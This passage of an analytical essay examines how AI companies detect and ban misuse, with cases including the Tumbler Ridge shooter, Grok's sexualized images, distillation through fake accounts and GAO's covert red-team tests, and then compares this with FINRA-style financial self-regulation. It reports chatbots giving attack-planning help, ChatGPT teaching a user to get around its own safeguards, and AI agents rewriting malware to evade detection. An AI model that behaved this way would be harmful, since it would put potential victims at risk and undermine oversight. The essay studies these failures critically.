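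Even a company with full records of an account may know little about the harm its user caused. The Cambodian scammers' ChatGPT prompts suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not check either figure.

The most systematic of these publications is the study by Guru and colleagues, who examined 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 according to the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and the actual or possible damage.

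About two-thirds of the users wanted help developing malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Technical skill did not predict the rest of the score well. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

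Guru and colleagues read the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, although they accept that better detection may have contributed. The sample is another reason for caution, because it leaves out accounts with little evidence, which may include attackers whom Anthropic stopped early or who revealed little, and it cannot include anyone Anthropic never caught. The study is good evidence of what some attackers ask for, but much weaker evidence of how common each kind of misuse is or whether misuse as a whole is growing.

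### The missing denominator

A count of bans has the same weakness. Suppose one company bans 900 of its 1,000 misusers and another bans 9,000 of its 100,000. The second company can report ten times as many bans, but it has caught 9% of its misusers while the first has caught 90%. Outsiders cannot judge either company because they see the number of bans but not the total number of misusers.

Ban counts can even rise as policing gets worse. A scammer who comes back nine times may add ten bans to the total, while a better sign-up check would have kept him out and added none. OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them is similarly limited, because the company published only the ratio, though it must have some idea of both quantities to make the comparison.

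Wrongful bans would be much easier to measure than the other unknown. An outside reviewer could re-examine a random sample of 1,000 bans. If 50 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. Anthropic publishes its totals without this kind of audit.

Missed misuse is far harder to measure. In the worked example, the classifier overlooked 100 misusers among the 9.9 million accounts it did not flag. Even a perfect review of a million of those accounts, chosen at random, would find only about ten misusers, and would require searching the conversations of almost a million innocent people. Counting the cases that outsiders discover first takes less work but gives a biased estimate, because some crimes are much easier to notice than others.

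### Where a ban stops working

Even a correct ban may not stop the scam worker, who can open another account or move to a different service. Google found hacking groups that pool many accounts and use software to replace them, so losing one account barely disrupts them. OpenAI has banned "Stop News", a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban. It also linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to people whose accounts OpenAI had closed in 2024.

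In the clearest case, a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, as OpenAI intended. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Banned users can move to other services, but this displacement has limits. Some underground services that advertise their own unrestricted models secretly run on commercial ones, as Google found with Xanthorox, so their customers are still within reach of the AI companies. And the propagandists in OpenAI's June 2026 report got around its ban on use in China when they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI does not know why, but if the propagandists found ChatGPT better, losing it would have left them with tools they considered worse.

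Misuse is also harder to detect when it comes through business customers. When a person uses a model through another firm's app, the AI company may see the prompts without knowing who wrote them or what happened to the answers. Some firms also negotiate contracts that bar the AI company from keeping copies of their conversations, so it cannot go back and look for a pattern. When Claude runs on another company's platform, Anthropic depends on working with that platform to spot violations, and it says its scanning for child-abuse images covers only its own services.

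A company could close some of these gaps by storing more conversations and demanding proof of identity from everyone, but users would lose privacy. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell their families, and hackers can steal whatever a company stores, while governments can demand it. Protecting privacy also makes the companies' claims harder to check. Guru and colleagues anonymized their 832 accounts, which protects anyone Anthropic banned by mistake but also prevents outsiders from finding out whether there were such mistakes.

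Developers cannot enforce bans on people who use downloadable models. According to the status reports that the Chinese user entered into ChatGPT, the wider effort to silence critics used at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, along with AI models running on its own computers. The developer of such a model has to rely on training it to refuse certain requests and on its license conditions.

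## What do incidents and outside tests show about AI companies' policing?

Most public accounts of AI misuse come from the company that caught it, so they mostly describe policing that eventually worked. A few cases came to light instead through a mass shooting, pictures that anyone on a social network could see, or government investigators who tried to get past the safeguards. These cases are better evidence of how the policing fails.

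### A ban without a call to the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

The company had done the difficult part by picking out her account for conversations that suggested violent intentions. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff then considered a referral to the police and decided that the conversations did not warrant one. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which is a law firm's page and not a neutral source. Edelson also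 cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact Canadian police, and that company leaders decided against it. British Columbia has since sued, and alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who overruled the safety staff. That allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

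OpenAI argued in its defense that referring too many people would invade users' privacy and cause distress, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. The concern is reasonable, since most of the users it flagged for similar conversations were probably harmless. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report about a teenager's messages to a chatbot.

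But the policy had a flaw that was foreseeable. Someone planning an attack months ahead may be a credible threat without being an imminent one. A rule that requires both therefore screens out the warnings that would give police the most time to act. Van Rootselaar's attack came more than seven months after the ban.

The ban also failed. OpenAI had closed the account that worried its staff, but the shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second one. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes how she got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI found the second account only after the police had announced her name.

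The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A journalist eventually made some of the conversations public. They showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. This failure is different from the one OpenAI had acknowledged in February, and the company could have found it before the journalist did.

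Some things changed after the attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI executives met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting "disappointing". Days after that, the company said it would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). It is hard to tell how far the threshold for referral moved without the figure for the same months of 2025, and only the police know how many of the referrals were useful.

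### Pictures that anyone could see

The misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was publicly visible without an investigation. xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual images since August 2025, and it owned the social network X, where users could call on Grok by replying to a post. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women in other people's photos or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures.

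The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images, so the figure for children is based on roughly 100 pictures. CCDH counted swimwear as "sexualized" and could not tell which of the people shown had consented. If only a tenth of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented, Grok would still have produced more than 27,000 such images a day.

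On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok through replies. The British prime minister's office said this insulted victims by turning the feature into a premium service. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On January 14, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In the following weeks, Reuters journalists found that Grok still often made sexualized images of their colleagues, even after the journalists told it that the subjects did not consent.

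xAI had built a product that did what the abusers asked, so this failure had little to do with detection, appeals or police referrals. Banning abusers one at a time would have been a slow fix. Outsiders could see both the misuse and xAI's response and put pressure on the company, which changed course within about two weeks. They could not have applied that pressure if Grok had delivered the pictures privately, as most image generators do.

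### Thousands of fake accounts

AI companies have a strong incentive to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, so their efforts to prevent it are a fair test of what a motivated company can do. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a heavy user. In one case, a reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

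Anthropic found and disclosed the campaigns itself. It said it had tightened its checks on the kinds of account the copiers favored, built new classifiers, and shared technical signs of copying with other AI companies. These measures have not ended the copying. In September 2026, Anthropic reported only one case of misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, and that case was distillation.

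Kornbluh cites the tens of thousands of fake accounts as evidence of lax security at the AI labs. Security may have been somewhat lax, but weak incentives are a poor explanation, since the accounts were stealing from the company itself. The case suggests that better incentives would have a limited effect against equally well-organized fraudsters or hackers. If a company cannot keep out 24,000 accounts that are stealing from it, a larger fine for missing other people's losses will not be enough to keep out a determined criminal group.

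### An operation that Microsoft also saw

The clearest success with some outside confirmation involves a Russian espionage campaign. Anthropic reports that hackers used Claude to run much of an operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security software detected one of the hackers' tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

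The hackers also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travelers such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft's threat researchers described the same method of theft under the name CaptiveCrunch, so a second company with its own sources had seen part of the same campaign.

Microsoft's work supports the claim that the campaign was real. Only Anthropic and the hackers are in a position to know what Claude contributed and how much the hackers lost when Anthropic cut them off. By then, the hackers had already taken mail records from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Stopping the operation partway had some value for the people it would have targeted next, but it did not prevent these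 thefts.

### Government investigators pose as attackers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. These were the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that the agency chose with experts' help: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled them A to D, without revealing which was which.

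Each test would end when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it, according to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the full report. All four platforms produced information, including specific targets, that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, and each did so in under 12 hours. GAO checked the results through research, visits to the suggested locations and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Investigators found that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, high walls would have made the targets difficult to see, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO did not build or attack anything, and it could not verify every step.

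GAO is concerned that the platforms took only hours to assemble existing information into a plan, when a person would have needed weeks or months. This speed matters most for attackers who are impatient or not very capable, who probably outnumber patient, capable ones.

Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point. GAO lists refusals, removed content and suspended accounts, but no call to the police, although two of the four tests involved plans for a mass killing. One company suspended the covert account only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

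The companies' replies differed in tone more than in substance:

- **Anthropic** accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it.
- **Google** pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.
- **OpenAI** welcomed the chance to respond. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy.
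- **SpaceXAI**, which now runs Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

OpenAI's three in 325 is a failure rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, a user would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one response that broke the rules in 100 responses. GAO may also have put its plan together partly from responses that OpenAI considers acceptable. As with the dating-app messages, judging each response separately can miss the harm they do together.

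GAO ran each test only once (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026), so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed. If the safeguards held half the time against testers this persistent, all four would fail together only about once in 16 attempts. So the safeguards, at least in the versions that were public in the spring, are probably quite weak against someone who keeps trying. Kornbluh cites the tests as proof that letting the industry write its own rules has failed. The tests support her on the companies' safeguards, but they don't show whether regulation would have worked better, because GAO had no regulated AI industry for comparison.

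### Ten chatbots compared

GAO withheld the companies' names, so its results can't be used to rank them. An earlier test by CCDH and CNN can be used to rank companies, within limits. Testers posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland opened accounts and asked ten chatbots for help in scenarios that included school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses and dates the results to March 11, 2026.

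| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Testing period | Spring 2026 | November–December 2025 |
| Chatbots | 4 | 10 |
| Amount of testing | One test each, up to 24 working hours | 18 scenarios, about 70 responses each |
| Results by company | Withheld | Published |
| Main result | All 4 gave usable attack information | Chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses |

The companies differed widely. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and that only Claude consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of responses. The average across all ten chatbots was 12%. If each chatbot gave about the same number of responses, the other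 nine averaged about 5%.

With about 70 responses per chatbot, Claude's 76% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but chance cannot explain a gap of 70 points. Companies selling similar products to much the same customers under similar laws had made very different choices about what their models would do for a child who talked about killing people. Better behavior was evidently possible at the time, since one company had achieved it.

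Claude was also one of the four platforms that gave GAO what it wanted a few months later. The two results are compatible because CCDH and CNN tested how a chatbot treats a teenager who asks for help, while GAO tested how long it keeps refusing adults whose job is to get past its safeguards. A parent might care more about the first test and a counterterrorism officer about the second. Neither test shows much about the rest of a company's policing, such as whether anyone at Perplexity noticed that a supposed 13-year-old was planning a bombing.

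### How cases come to light

These cases overrepresent failures that end in a death or a public scandal and include hardly any quiet ones, which limits what they can prove. Van Rootselaar's account came to light because she killed eight people, the police named her, and someone at OpenAI talked to a newspaper. If OpenAI had overlooked a fraudster in the same way, the victims would probably never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

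Successes also go unreported. If one in 100 of OpenAI's police referrals prevented a real attack, 200 referrals a quarter would prevent eight attacks a year. Some of these cases would lead to a trial, where the source of the tip might become public, but others would end with a police visit and nothing to report. Even an announced success can be hard to interpret. Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, and outsiders have no obvious way to check why they failed.

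The known incidents reveal much more about where policing failed than about how common failures are, so counting them cannot establish that OpenAI polices its users worse than Google does. OpenAI detected a dangerous user and kept the information to itself. Anthropic had a motive to keep copiers out but still let in thousands. xAI could see the abuse on its own website and at first restricted it to paying customers. A remedy for one of these failures would have done little about the others. A duty to warn the police would not have changed Grok's settings, and stricter identity checks would not have changed OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

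Tests are needed to measure how often safeguards work, because testers can decide what to try before they know the result. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO still has its prompts and stopping rule, so it could check these claims by running the same tests again, several times per platform. It could also leave the accounts open afterward and record how long each company takes to notice and whether anyone calls the police.

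## How has self-regulation worked in finance, and where has it failed?

American stockbrokers have policed one another for more than two centuries. In 1791 a group of New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and refused to deal with anyone who broke them. Their successors answer to FINRA, the brokerage firms' self-regulatory organization, and above it to the SEC. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants AI companies to set up a similar body. FINRA and its predecessor have had some serious failures over almost 90 years. Outsiders know a good deal about those failures because finance produces public evidence, such as prices, complaints and punishments. AI companies' self-policing produces little evidence of this kind.

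### How FINRA works

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and gave it authority over the stock exchanges. But dealers did much of their trading off the exchanges, through informal networks, and the SEC was too small to follow it. Instead of enlarging the agency, Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938, which let dealers form associations that would write rules and punish members who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. Congress has required the SEC to approve changes to the rules since 1975, and nearly every brokerage firm to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) since 1983. In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which is now the only association of its kind.

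FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. A firm that FINRA expels has no rival association to join, so it generally has to stop trading securities.

If a brokerage firm charges excessive commissions, FINRA may find out from a complaint, from an examination of the firm's books or from its own computers, which processed about 885 billion market events on an average day in 2025. It carried out 970 risk-based scheduled examinations that year, or about three for every ten firms, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns.

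If the evidence is strong enough, enforcement staff bring charges before a hearing panel, which may include people from other member firms. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the evidence afresh, and finally to a federal court of appeals. The table's figures come from the annual report, FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

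| | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Firms and people overseen | About 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people |
| Budget for operating expenses, 2026 | $1.224 billion, about 11% less than in 2025 |
| Budgeted staff, 2026 | 3,812, down from 4,382 in 2025 |
| Fines, 2025 | $74.2 million |
| Repayments to customers that FINRA ordered, 2025 | $17.1 million |
| People barred or suspended, 2025 | 187 barred, 235 suspended |
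| Firms expelled or suspended, 2025 | 1 expelled, 4 suspended |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, 2025 | 1,729 |

FINRA barred about one registered person in 3,400. Its disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number may have fallen because brokers are behaving better or because FINRA is going easier on them. FINRA says it is trying to resolve more problems early, and it has expanded a program that lets firms fix possible systemic faults informally instead of going through a formal review.

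Most of FINRA's money comes from its members, who pay according to their revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. FINRA does not count on fines when it sets its budget, and staff pay does not depend on them, so nobody there has a financial reason to punish the innocent. But FINRA could be too lenient with the firms that fund it. In 2025 the board approved $150 million in rebates to members, about twice what FINRA collected in fines. The rebates followed a jump in fee income from heavy trading, and a nonprofit has good reason to return a surplus. However, the board chose to return it while cutting budgeted staff by 13%.

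FINRA's by-laws require public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The NASD first gave outsiders a majority in early 1996, while the SEC was investigating it.

### The missing eighths

Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer posted one price at which it would buy a stock and a higher price at which it would sell. Dealers earned the difference, called the spread, at their customers' expense. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them before prices moved would lose $125 if the spread was an eighth and $250 if it was a quarter.

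Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths, so the spread could not fall below 25 cents. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the question of whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

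Several national newspapers reported the finding that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. Because spreads fell so suddenly after the news coverage, it is unlikely that the earlier, wider spreads reflected the real cost of trading.

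The NASD owned Nasdaq and also regulated its dealers, and it had known for years that they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths. According to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, members of its trading committee discussed the habit in June 1990. One called it an "ethic", and others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls asking why. The committee decided to leave this "internal" matter to a traders' trade association. Two years later, a senior executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD still did not investigate. After a 1994 study documented the missing quotes, the NASD issued denials and set out to discredit the finding with its own research. Under its contract with one outside economist, it could block publication by paying $1,000.

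The NASD's structure made this outcome likely. Dealer firms held most of the seats on the main committees that ran the market and disciplined its members. Staff needed an industry committee's permission to bring a disciplinary case, and the same committee then decided the case.

Meanwhile, the NASD was policing other firms energetically. Its dealers disliked certain brokerages that relied heavily on an automatic system for small orders, because the system forced dealers to honor their posted prices at once. The NASD listed a telephone number for reporting these brokerages, ran special inspections of some, and delayed membership applications from firms likely to trade the same way. When such brokerages filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that dealers had refused to trade at their posted prices, an NASD committee threw out most of them, using criteria that contradicted the NASD's own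 rule. The NASD brought six formal cases over such refusals against the larger firms, which also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, from 1991 to 1994, and 13 in 1995, when it knew the SEC was concerned.

The Nasdaq dealers got the leniency that the model by DeMarzo and colleagues predicts, and the NASD also directed its enforcement at firms the dealers wanted to get rid of. An outsider who counted the NASD's inspections and disciplinary cases might have thought it was vigilant.

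The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, agreed to end the industry committees' veto over cases, and committed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and staff. From January 1997, Nasdaq also had to include the prices that dealers posted on separate electronic networks when it displayed the best available price, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). This gave customers some protection that did not depend on the NASD's willingness to punish misconduct.

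The SEC therefore worked as a public backstop, but it acted late. It had supervised the NASD throughout, yet it took publicity about the academic study to prompt its investigation. Christie and Schultz could do that study because researchers had access to dealers' quotes, as they do not to AI users' conversations.

### Two frauds at the edge of the remit

The NASD had a clear duty to police Nasdaq's dealers. FINRA's responsibility was less clear in the Madoff and Stanford frauds, which were exposed within a few months of each other in 2008 and 2009.

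Bernard Madoff ran a New York brokerage that belonged to the NASD and later to FINRA, and he had once chaired Nasdaq's board. He took customers' money to invest and sent them statements of trades he had never made. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion. Madoff ran the fraud through the firm's investment advisory business. FINRA could inspect the brokerage, but investment advisers answer to the SEC or state regulators, and Madoff did not register as an adviser until 2006.

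FINRA's limited remit explains only part of the failure. In 2009, a special committee that FINRA set up to review its examinations concluded that examiners at Madoff's brokerage had come across facts about his advisory business that they should have pursued. The SEC had authority over both sides of the firm and did worse. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but had never checked with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

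Allen Stanford's American brokerage, another member firm, sold certificates of deposit issued by a bank he owned in Antigua. Customers held about $7 billion of them when the SEC sued in February 2009. FINRA had more authority here than in the Madoff case, because a member firm was selling the product to the public. But FINRA's staff were unsure whether an offshore bank's deposits counted as securities. The special committee found that the staff failed to act effectively on warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, which uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones. They told the agency's enforcement staff, who did little about it for years.

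Adding a public regulator to a private one should catch many more frauds if the two make different mistakes. If each missed 30% of frauds and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would escape both. But their mistakes can be closely related. Madoff could satisfy examiners from either body with the same false records, and in Stanford's case each had received warnings and was slow to act on them. A public regulator adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the SRO, or if both hesitate over the same legal question.

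### A benchmark run by the banks that used it

Britain's banks had even less supervision when they set the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR). This was a daily estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, including mortgages and company loans, depended on it. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran it. Each bank on a panel stated the rate it believed it could borrow at. The association discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest.

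The banks whose estimates set LIBOR also held contracts that gained or lost value as it moved. Suppose 16 banks submit estimates and LIBOR is the average of the middle eight. If a bank in that group shades its estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point and stays in the group, LIBOR moves by an eighth of that amount. On a $100 billion position over three months, that change is worth about $312,500. It would be hard to prove that the bank had lied, because it was estimating the interest rate on a loan it might never take out.

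The British Bankers' Association ran LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted these estimates to adjust them to benefit the traders' positions, and during the 2008 financial crisis some banks understated their costs to avoid looking weak. Press reports raised doubts in spring 2008, and the association reviewed LIBOR but left itself in charge. Administering LIBOR was not a regulated activity under British law, so no public authority oversaw the association as the SEC oversaw the NASD, the self-regulator for American brokers. Cases against the banks led to change. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities, and other banks later reached larger settlements. The British government brought LIBOR under regulation in 2013, and a new administrator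 replaced the association the following year.

Holding individuals responsible proved harder. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known LIBOR trader, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. The judgment did not undo the banks' settlements or vindicate the arrangement, in which a trade association asked its members for unverifiable figures in which they had a large financial stake.

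### What happens to a broker with a record

FINRA publishes brokers' employment histories and disciplinary records on a website called BrokerCheck. This makes it easier to study ordinary discipline, which famous scandals reveal little about. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to measure misconduct among financial advisers, most of whom are legally brokers. The measure includes customer disputes that ended in a settlement, regulatory and criminal offenses, and dismissals for cause. A settlement does not always mean guilt, and the records omit misconduct that nobody reported.

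*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) summarizes data on 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a misconduct record, rising to more than 15% at some of the largest firms, and roughly a third of those with records were repeat offenders. Of every 100 advisers who had recently committed misconduct, about 48 left their firm within a year, compared with 19 of every 100 other advisers. But roughly half of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, so about 75 of the original 100 were still working in it.

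These advisers tended to move to firms that already employed people with misconduct records and punished misconduct lightly. Matvos and Seru think such firms survive because some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties where incomes and college education were below the national average.

A banned AI user who moves to another company is like a dismissed adviser who finds a new firm. Unlike AI companies, though, brokerage firms could look up an adviser's past, and they hired him anyway. A shared list of banned users would therefore stop few of them unless AI companies also had a reason to turn customers away.

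The firms also disciplined advisers unevenly. After misconduct, 55% of female advisers left their firms within a year, compared with 46% of male advisers, and women were less likely to find another job in the industry. The women's misconduct was less costly on average, so severity does not explain the gap. Matvos and Seru found no such gap at firms with equal numbers of male and female executives.

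Publicity may have had some effect. In 2016 Egan and colleagues named the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct. *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), an American Economic Association interview with Egan, reports that the share of advisers with misconduct records at those firms later fell from 12.3% to 11%, but barely changed at the next 20 firms, which had not been named. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because firms at the extreme of a ranking tend to drift back toward the average. But at least one of the named firms told reporters it was getting rid of repeat offenders.

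BrokerCheck is less useful when records are missing from it. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint, and *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that those who succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. If arbitrators were mostly erasing false complaints, these brokers should have behaved much like others. FINRA tightened the rules in October 2023. Most requests now need unanimous approval from three arbitrators drawn from a special roster, and state regulators can take part in the hearing.

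Critics also complain that FINRA leaves some of its powers unused. It can label a high-risk firm "restricted", but it labeled no firms in the first year, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting cited by Kahn. SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, though it worked from public information and isn't neutral, since it advises law firms in securities disputes. FINRA's rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by dismissing enough risky staff, so the threat could have worked even if no firm was labeled. This would be a good defense if FINRA could identify firms that had made such cuts.

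Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, argues that its fines are too low and that some large firms would rather pay a few million dollars occasionally than spend what it takes to comply. Customer settlements seem to cost firms much more than FINRA's fines do, which lends him some support. In Matvos and Seru's data, settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, more than six times the fines FINRA imposed in 2025, though the figures come from different years. In response to the general criticism, FINRA says that it sets each fine by the facts of the case and its published guidelines, and that its highest priority is getting money back to customers.

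### The case for keeping it

The strongest argument for FINRA is that it does work someone else would otherwise have to do. The SEC has roughly as many staff, and it also has to oversee listed companies, investment funds, advisers and exchanges. FINRA currently costs taxpayers nothing. If Congress abolished it, Congress would have to raise about $1.2 billion a year from taxpayers or new fees, or accept fewer inspections. FINRA also sent about seven cases per working day to other authorities in 2025, so some public enforcement depends on a private body to detect misconduct.

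FINRA also argues that it benefits from its members' expertise, because firms comment on proposed rules and serve on its committees. A broker may recognize a dubious trade that a government lawyer might not understand. But the NASD's trading committee also had expertise, and its members understood why odd-eighth quotes were missing. Expertise improves enforcement only when the experts do not control whether a case goes ahead.

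An SRO can also act against conduct that no statute clearly forbids. FINRA requires its members to follow "just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase inherited from the NASD's first rulebook. Congress could not easily write a criminal law that vague, but a professional body can work out what the phrase means case by case. Because the standard is vague, a firm accused of violating it has reason to want an independent appeal.

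None of this proves that FINRA prevents more misconduct than a larger SEC would, because nobody has tested both arrangements in the American brokerage industry. But the SEC's handling of the Madoff and Stanford frauds makes it hard to assume that a purely public system would have done better.

### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, replaced a yearly account fee of $100 with one of $5,000 a month. FINRA brought charges in 2019. A hearing panel found in March 2022 that Alpine had charged unfair prices and misused customers' assets. It ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million, stop charging the fees and leave FINRA. Alpine's appeal suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop charging the fees. In April 2023 FINRA accused the firm of violating that order more than 35,000 times and started a fast-track case to expel it, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses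 Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts.

Alpine had already sued. It argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much of the government's power or a part of the government whose officials the president should appoint. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a narrow version of the first argument. The court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because the firm might go out of business before the review ended. FINRA changed its rules to require the review first. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge on June 2, 2025, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*.

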